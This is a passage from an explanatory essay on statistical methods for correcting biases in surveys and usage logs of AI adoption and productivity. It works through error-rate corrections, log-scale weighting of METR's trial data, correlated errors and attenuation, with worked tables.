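A bigger survey doesn't help much with this. Suppose the survey has 20,000 respondents, while the error rates come from a validation study of 100 users and 100 non-users. The 50% estimate then has a 95% margin of error of about 5 percentage points, and 97% of the variance comes from the validation study. To cut the margin to 2 points, researchers would need to check the answers of about 800 users and 800 non-users.

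The problem is worse for anything rare. Edwards and colleagues describe 225 pregnant people who took a rapid HIV test, of whom 12, or 5.3%, tested positive. Correcting for test errors lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are consistent with zero. About four-fifths of the variance comes from estimating specificity on only 32 uninfected people. Surveys about rare kinds of AI use, such as leaving agents to work overnight, have the same weakness, because mistaken yes answers can outnumber true ones.

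Error rates measured for one behaviour may not apply to another. In the German phone study by Wenz and colleagues, self-reports and logs both showed 66% of participants using online banking, but the two sources didn't match for 32% of individuals. If the logs were right, self-reports correctly identified about 76% of users (sensitivity) and 53% of non-users (specificity). Applying those rates to the 45% who report using AI gives an estimated true share of −7%. Edwards and colleagues explain that such impossible results can arise when the assumed error rates are wrong or don't transfer to the people surveyed.

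The formula can correct logs too. *Evolving with AI* counted developers as AI users only if they used one company's assistant in its code editor, so developers who used other AI tools may have been counted as non-users. If such a log identified 60% of AI users (an assumed figure) and never counted a non-user as a user, a logged share of 30% would mean a true share of 0.30 / 0.60 = 50%.

### Combining two estimates of speed

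Estimates of amounts need a different method, because they can be wrong by any degree. For speed, it is convenient to treat the errors as multiples:

report = truth × bias × noise

Here, bias is the mean bias expressed as a factor, and noise is the random error. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

ln(report) = ln(truth) + ln(bias) + ln(noise)

To estimate the true speedup, the forecaster divides the reported speedup by the expected bias. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers overstated their speed by a factor of 1.19 / 0.80 ≈ 1.49. If a group of engineers now reports working 2.0 times as fast with AI, the corrected figure is 2.0 / 1.49 ≈ 1.34.

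In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (2009), Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues use this kind of correction to combine medical studies of uneven quality. Since they don't know the exact size of each bias, they add its variance to the study's sampling variance, then weight the study by 1/(total variance). In their example, about a treatment for pregnant women, the adjustment moved the combined estimate by about 10% but almost tripled its variance. They consider quality scores an inadequate way to weight studies, partly because a score doesn't account for the direction of a bias.

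Researchers have corrected self-reports this way before. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* (Villner and Bottai, 2025) describes a series of analyses that adjusted observational studies after separate research on self-reporting bias found that the median study overestimated the effect of treatment by 30%.

For the engineers' corrected figure of 1.34, a standard deviation of 0.36 on the log scale is reasonable. It has three parts:

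- 0.08 for chance variation in METR's trial, based on its confidence interval of 2% to 39%.
- 0.18 for the wording of the question. This is half the distance, on the log scale, between the lowest and highest medians that METR got from its three questions about value, 1.4x and 2x.
- 0.30 for the possibility that these engineers misjudge AI by a different amount from the developers in the trial. This number is an assumption.

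The variances of independent errors add, so the combined standard deviation is √(0.08² + 0.18² + 0.30²) ≈ 0.36. This means the true value has a 95% probability of being within a factor of about two of the estimate.

Surveying more engineers would barely reduce the total uncertainty. If individual answers scatter with a log standard deviation of 0.6, which is also an assumption, the sampling error is 0.15 with 16 respondents and 0.015 with 1,600. Combining that in quadrature with the 0.30 for an unknown bias gives a total of 0.34 with 16 respondents and 0.30 with 1,600.

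The log-based estimate also needs correcting before it goes into the average. If transcripts show a time savings factor of 4 for engineers who spend half of their day coding with an agent, those engineers work 2.5 times as fast over the whole day. But if 47% of the estimated time to do that coding by hand was for work they would otherwise have skipped, as it was for one person in METR's (2026) transcript study, and that work had no value, the 2.5 would fall to about 1.6. METR's AI judge also tends to overestimate how long work takes by hand, so this example uses a corrected figure of 1.5.

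We also assume that this figure has a log standard deviation of 0.40, slightly more than the survey's. METR's check of its judge was small, and Epoch AI warns that the result doesn't apply directly to estimates based on merged code.

The weight of each source is its share of the total when the forecaster adds up 1/variance for both:

| | Survey | Logs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected estimate | 1.34x | 1.5x |
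| Natural logarithm | 0.296 | 0.405 |
| Standard deviation | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 1 / variance | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Weight | 55% | 45% |

The weighted average of the logarithms is 0.55 × 0.296 + 0.45 × 0.405 ≈ 0.345, which converts back to a speed-up of about 1.4 times. The combined standard deviation is 1 / √(7.7 + 6.3) ≈ 0.27, so the 95% range runs from about 0.8 to 2.4. AI has probably made these engineers faster, but the range includes both a slight slowdown and more than a doubling of speed.

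### If the old gap no longer applies

METR's gap comes from early 2025, so it could easily be out of date, and METR's later trial can't replace it because of selection effects. The next table varies the assumed bias in the survey and keeps the log-based estimate and both standard deviations the same.

| Assumption about the engineers' reports | Corrected survey figure | Combined estimate | 95% range |
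|---|---|---|---|
| They overstate time saved by 39 percentage points | 1.12x | 1.3x | 0.8x to 2.2x |
| They overstate speed by a factor of 1.49 | 1.34x | 1.4x | 0.8x to 2.4x |
| The gap is half as large on the log scale | 1.64x | 1.6x | 0.9x to 2.7x |
| They have no bias | 2.0x | 1.8x | 1.0x to 3.0x |
| They understate speed, as in the Copilot trial | 2.95x | 2.2x | 1.3x to 3.7x |

The top two rows both rely on METR's trial and differ only in whether the error is a factor or a number of percentage points. Moving from the top row to the bottom one raises the combined estimate from 1.3 to 2.2. If the forecaster keeps the factor of 1.49 and changes only the weights, the estimate stays between 1.34 and 1.5.

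In the Copilot trial, participants took 56% less time but thought they had saved 35%. Their reported speed was therefore about 0.68 times their actual speed, which is close to the reciprocal of METR's 1.49. Averaging the two trials on the log scale gives a bias of about zero, with a standard deviation of 0.56. A forecaster who used that average would give the survey a weight of only 32%, and the combined estimate would be 1.6, with a range of 0.9 to 3.1.

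For forecasts about engineers at work, METR's trial deserves more weight than the Copilot trial because its developers worked on their own large projects instead of a standard exercise. But the two trials disagree, which is a good reason to distrust any narrow range based on METR's trial alone.

### Errors that both sources share

The range of 0.8 to 2.4 assumes that the errors in the survey and the logs are independent. They probably aren't, because task substitution can inflate both. An engineer who uses an agent to build an unnecessary dashboard may report a huge speed-up, and an AI judge reading the transcript will credit many hours of work. The two estimates then agree even though the dashboard has little value.

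Even logs that start from a list of people's old tasks can overstate AI's value if people shift their time towards the work it speeds up most. METR examined Anthropic's calculation that Claude could raise productivity by about 17%. People use Claude for tasks that make up around 11% of work, weighted by wages, and it makes those tasks about five times as fast, which gives 0.11 × ln(5) ≈ 0.17. But each task in the government database covers many smaller ones. A translator might use Claude for paragraphs that it handles five times as fast, while most of the translator's old work speeds up much less. METR argues that if people shift their time towards those paragraphs, a very large speed-up on the observed chats can come with a very small gain in value.

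Nisius (2014), in *On the combination of correlated estimates of a physics observable*, gives the formulas for combining two estimates whose errors are related. Let *z* be the standard deviation of the less precise estimate divided by that of the more precise one, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors:

weight of the less precise estimate = (1 − *ρz*) / (1 − 2*ρz* + *z*²)

combined standard deviation = smaller standard deviation × √(*z*²(1 − *ρ*²) / (1 − 2*ρz* + *z*²))

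For the engineers, *z* is 0.40 / 0.36 ≈ 1.11. Nobody has measured *ρ* for surveys and logs of AI use, so every value in the next table is an assumption.

| Correlation of errors | Weight of the logs | Combined estimate | Standard deviation | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 1.4x | 0.27 | 0.8x to 2.4x |
| 0.5 | 40% | 1.4x | 0.33 | 0.7x to 2.7x |
| 0.9 | 0% | 1.3x | 0.36 | 0.7x to 2.7x |
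| 0.99 | −289% | 1.0x | 0.30 | 0.5x to 1.8x |

With a correlation of 0.5 between the survey and log errors, adding the logs to the corrected survey reduces the standard deviation only from 0.36 to 0.33, and the range stays the same to one decimal place. If the errors were independent, the logs would reduce the standard deviation to 0.27, a drop three times as large.

The bottom row shows why a forecaster shouldn't assume an almost perfect correlation just to be safe. Above 0.9, the formula gives the logs a negative weight, the combined estimate falls below both sources, and the range narrows again. Valassi and Chierici (2013), in *Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements*, warn that assuming full correlation isn't truly conservative for this reason. A forecaster who suspects that nearly all the error is shared is better off using the more precise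 source alone.

Nisius recommends using the standard deviations and correlation of two estimates, not their values, to decide whether to combine them. A forecaster who follows this rule can't drop the logs just because the estimate from them is inconvenient.

The estimates 1.34 and 1.5 are not reliable lower and upper limits, because the truth often lies outside the interval between two estimates. Even two unbiased, independent estimates fall on the same side of the truth half of the time. This rises to two-thirds of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to about 86% if the correlation is 0.9.

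Accounting for the correlation widens the range but doesn't remove an error that pushes both estimates in the same direction. If task substitution still inflates both corrected figures by a factor of 1.2, the combined estimate should fall from 1.4 to about 1.2. Villner and Bottai note that averaging biased estimates gives the right answer only if the biases point in opposite directions and cancel once weighted.

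### Levels and trends

A constant bias makes a level wrong but cancels out of a growth rate:

true growth factor = reported growth factor / growth factor of the bias

In METR's survey, the median respondent put value uplift at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, a rise of 54%. If respondents exaggerated by a factor of 1.49 in both years, the true figures would be 0.87x and 1.34x, but the rise would still be 54%. True uplift would have risen by 91% if the exaggeration factor fell to 1.2 as people gained experience, but by only 27% if it grew to 1.8. Even a constant exaggeration factor distorts growth in the excess over 1x, which the AI Futures Project's model extrapolates.

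A long series of self-reports is safer than a short one for estimating growth if the bias changes only once. If respondents go from overstating their usage by a factor of 1.2 to a factor of 1.5, the change adds 25% to reported growth. That is a serious error over one year, but over five years it adds less than 5% a year.

METR hopes to survey the same people repeatedly, so that it can compare the median respondent's prediction of 2.5x for March 2027 with what people report then. This would provide a check on the answers, but it couldn't show whether their bias had changed, because the prediction and the later answer are both self-reports.

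Changes in adoption are also easier to estimate than levels. Suppose the share of workers who say they use AI rises from 45% to 49%, with a specificity of 0.95 in both surveys. If sensitivity is also the same in both, at some value between 0.75 and 0.95, the true initial share could be anywhere from 44% to 57%, but the true rise is between 4.4 and 5.7 percentage points. *Checking individuals and sampling populations with imperfect tests* (2020) makes the same point about disease testing. Researchers can determine differences between proportions better than the proportions themselves, because uncertainty about a test's error rates affects all the results together. This no longer holds if sensitivity changes between the surveys, for example because the stigma of using AI fades.

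### Links between use and output

Random error does the most damage when a forecaster studies whether people who use AI more also produce more. It makes the relationship look weaker than it is, which statisticians call attenuation or regression dilution. *Reflection on modern methods* gives the formula for a straight-line relationship:

observed slope = reliability × true slope

reliability = variance of true use / (variance of true use + variance of the errors)

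Suppose each extra weekly hour of AI use raises a worker's output by 2%, and reported hours correlate at 0.38 with true hours, the pooled figure Parry and colleagues found for digital media. The reliability of the reported hours is then 0.38² ≈ 0.14, so the survey data would show a gain of only about 0.3% per hour. A forecaster could wrongly conclude that wider use of AI would hardly affect output.

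Multiplying the observed slope by seven to undo this would be risky. *Regression dilution bias* explains that the formula assumes the errors are unrelated to people's true use and to any errors in measuring the outcome. Parry and colleagues consider it unresolved whether errors in reported media use are random or systematic. Several studies found that accuracy depends on how much people use media, and one found that it depends on their well-being. If keen workers overstate both their AI use and their output, self-reports will exaggerate the relationship instead of understating it.

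The social media data of Zhao and colleagues show how much the assumption of purely random error matters. Reported and logged hours had a correlation of 0.64, so the formula gives a reliability of 0.41 and a multiplier of 2.4 for the slope. But purely random errors would have made the reports more spread out than the logs, and the two had the same standard deviation. With equal standard deviations and errors unrelated to the outcome, the observed slope is 0.64 times the true one, so the right multiplier is about 1.6.

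Asking people the same question twice doesn't solve the problem either. The difference between their answers measures random error, but someone who makes the same mistake both times will look reliable.

### Questions that a survey will settle

For questions that a future survey will settle, such as LEAP's about AI-assisted work hours, the forecaster has to put the bias back in:

expected survey result = expected true value × expected bias in that survey

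Suppose workers report twice as many hours of AI use as they really have. The Real-Time Population Survey's 5.3% for August 2026 would then mean a true share of 2.65%. If true use triples by the end of 2030, it will reach about 8%, but a forecaster predicting the survey's figure should answer 15.9%, provided workers still exaggerate by the same factor. If they get better at judging their use and that factor falls to 1.5, the answer should be 11.9%.

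Adoption questions work similarly, with the correction for yes-or-no answers running in reverse:

expected reported share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

With the error rates assumed earlier, a forecaster who expects 70% of workers to use AI should predict a survey result of 61%. If workers become more willing to admit using AI and sensitivity rises to 0.95, the forecaster should predict 68%.

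The forecaster should therefore give most of the weight here to earlier rounds of the same survey, even if logs measure the behaviour better. Logs can still help show whether the latest change in the survey's results is real. The forecaster should also allow for changes to the survey, such as the Census Bureau's new wording in late 2025.

### Which source deserves more weight

The best source depends on what is being measured. Surveys work well for adoption because they cover all the tools a person uses, and people remember fairly well whether they have used AI recently. Logs are much better for the content of requests. In a further check by Cheng and colleagues, roles in which AI gives a judgement or makes a decision were common in the logs but low or missing in people's own rankings in 49% of cases, compared with 19% for other roles.

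Surveys are especially likely to miss trivial uses. Yu and colleagues found that people used AI significantly more often than others had said they would on 8 of 12 easy tasks, but on only 3 of 12 difficult ones. A forecaster who always assumes people exaggerate would correct answers about easy tasks in the wrong direction.

Small staff surveys deserve little weight on questions about risk. METR (2026) gave little weight to Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, partly because earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get, a problem that a larger sample wouldn't fix.

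| Quantity | Source that deserves more weight | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who use AI | Representative surveys about the past week | Some users say no, and some don't notice built-in AI |
| One person's amount of use | Logs that cover all of that person's tools | A log of one product can miss most of the use |
| National average hours of use | Surveys with time bands, as a rough estimate | Nobody has checked workers' answers against complete logs |
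| Timing of a sudden change in use | Logs | Use may have moved to another product |
| What people ask AI to do | Logs | AI models guess the purpose without knowing the user's job |
| Which occupations use AI most | Surveys | Chat labels can credit one occupation with another's work |
| Time saved on a task | Randomised trials, then surveys and logs about equally | Both surveys and logs need a guess about work without AI |
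| Value of a person's work | Careful survey questions about value, alongside records of finished work | Answers vary with the wording, and records rarely show worth |
| Growth in uplift | Repeated measurements with the same method | The bias may change as tools and attitudes do |
| Result of a future survey | Earlier rounds of that survey | Wording or methods may change |

### When the evidence is too thin for formulas

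Formal weighting can make guesses look like measurements. In the engineers' example, the log-based estimate, its standard deviation, the correlation between the errors and the largest part of the survey's uncertainty were all assumptions. A result such as "1.41, with a range of 0.84 to 2.39" therefore suggests that the forecaster knows far more than they do.

Even medical researchers with hundreds of test samples have had trouble correcting for measurement error. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) discusses a survey of COVID-19 antibodies in Santa Clara. The survey's first version estimated the test's specificity from 371 known negative samples, three of which had tested positive. With so few samples, the researchers couldn't reliably tell true positives from false ones, and all but one of the statistical methods gave a confidence interval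 for prevalence that included zero. The study team then gathered results from 2,953 more negative samples. Forecasters of automation have much less data, since the main estimate of developers' bias comes from 16 people.

*The Measurement Revolution* (2026), a guide to using measurements made by AI, includes a checklist that is also useful for surveys and logs. The checklist covers how large the validation sample was, when researchers collected it, and what evidence supports the assumption that errors stayed the same in the data they want to correct. For METR's gap, the sample is small and more than a year old, and there is no good evidence that the error has stayed the same.

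More data wouldn't always make a weighting formula appropriate. Even with Anthropic's internal records, METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. If a rise in merged code could mean either that engineers produce three times as much or that agents write bloated code of little extra value, a weighted average may describe neither.

Forecasters who don't use a formula still make assumptions, however. A forecaster who enters a reported speed-up of 2.0 into a model uncorrected has assumed that the bias is exactly 1, and one who ignores the survey has assumed that it contains no information. Writing down the assumptions at least lets other people challenge them. Villner and Bottai also warn that when experts are wrong about a bias, their mistake carries over into the corrected result, which is another reason to show the correction.

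Sensitivity analysis is a good compromise, and Edwards and colleagues suggest it when there are no validation data. The forecaster tries a range of plausible error rates, excludes any that give impossible results, and reports how the answer changes. For the engineers, that means running the rest of the forecast separately with speed-ups of 1.3, 1.8 and 2.2, and stating the bias that each assumes. The dispute about self-reports hardly matters if all three lead to similar dates for automation. If the dates are years apart, measuring the bias better would help more than averaging the sources in a more elaborate way.
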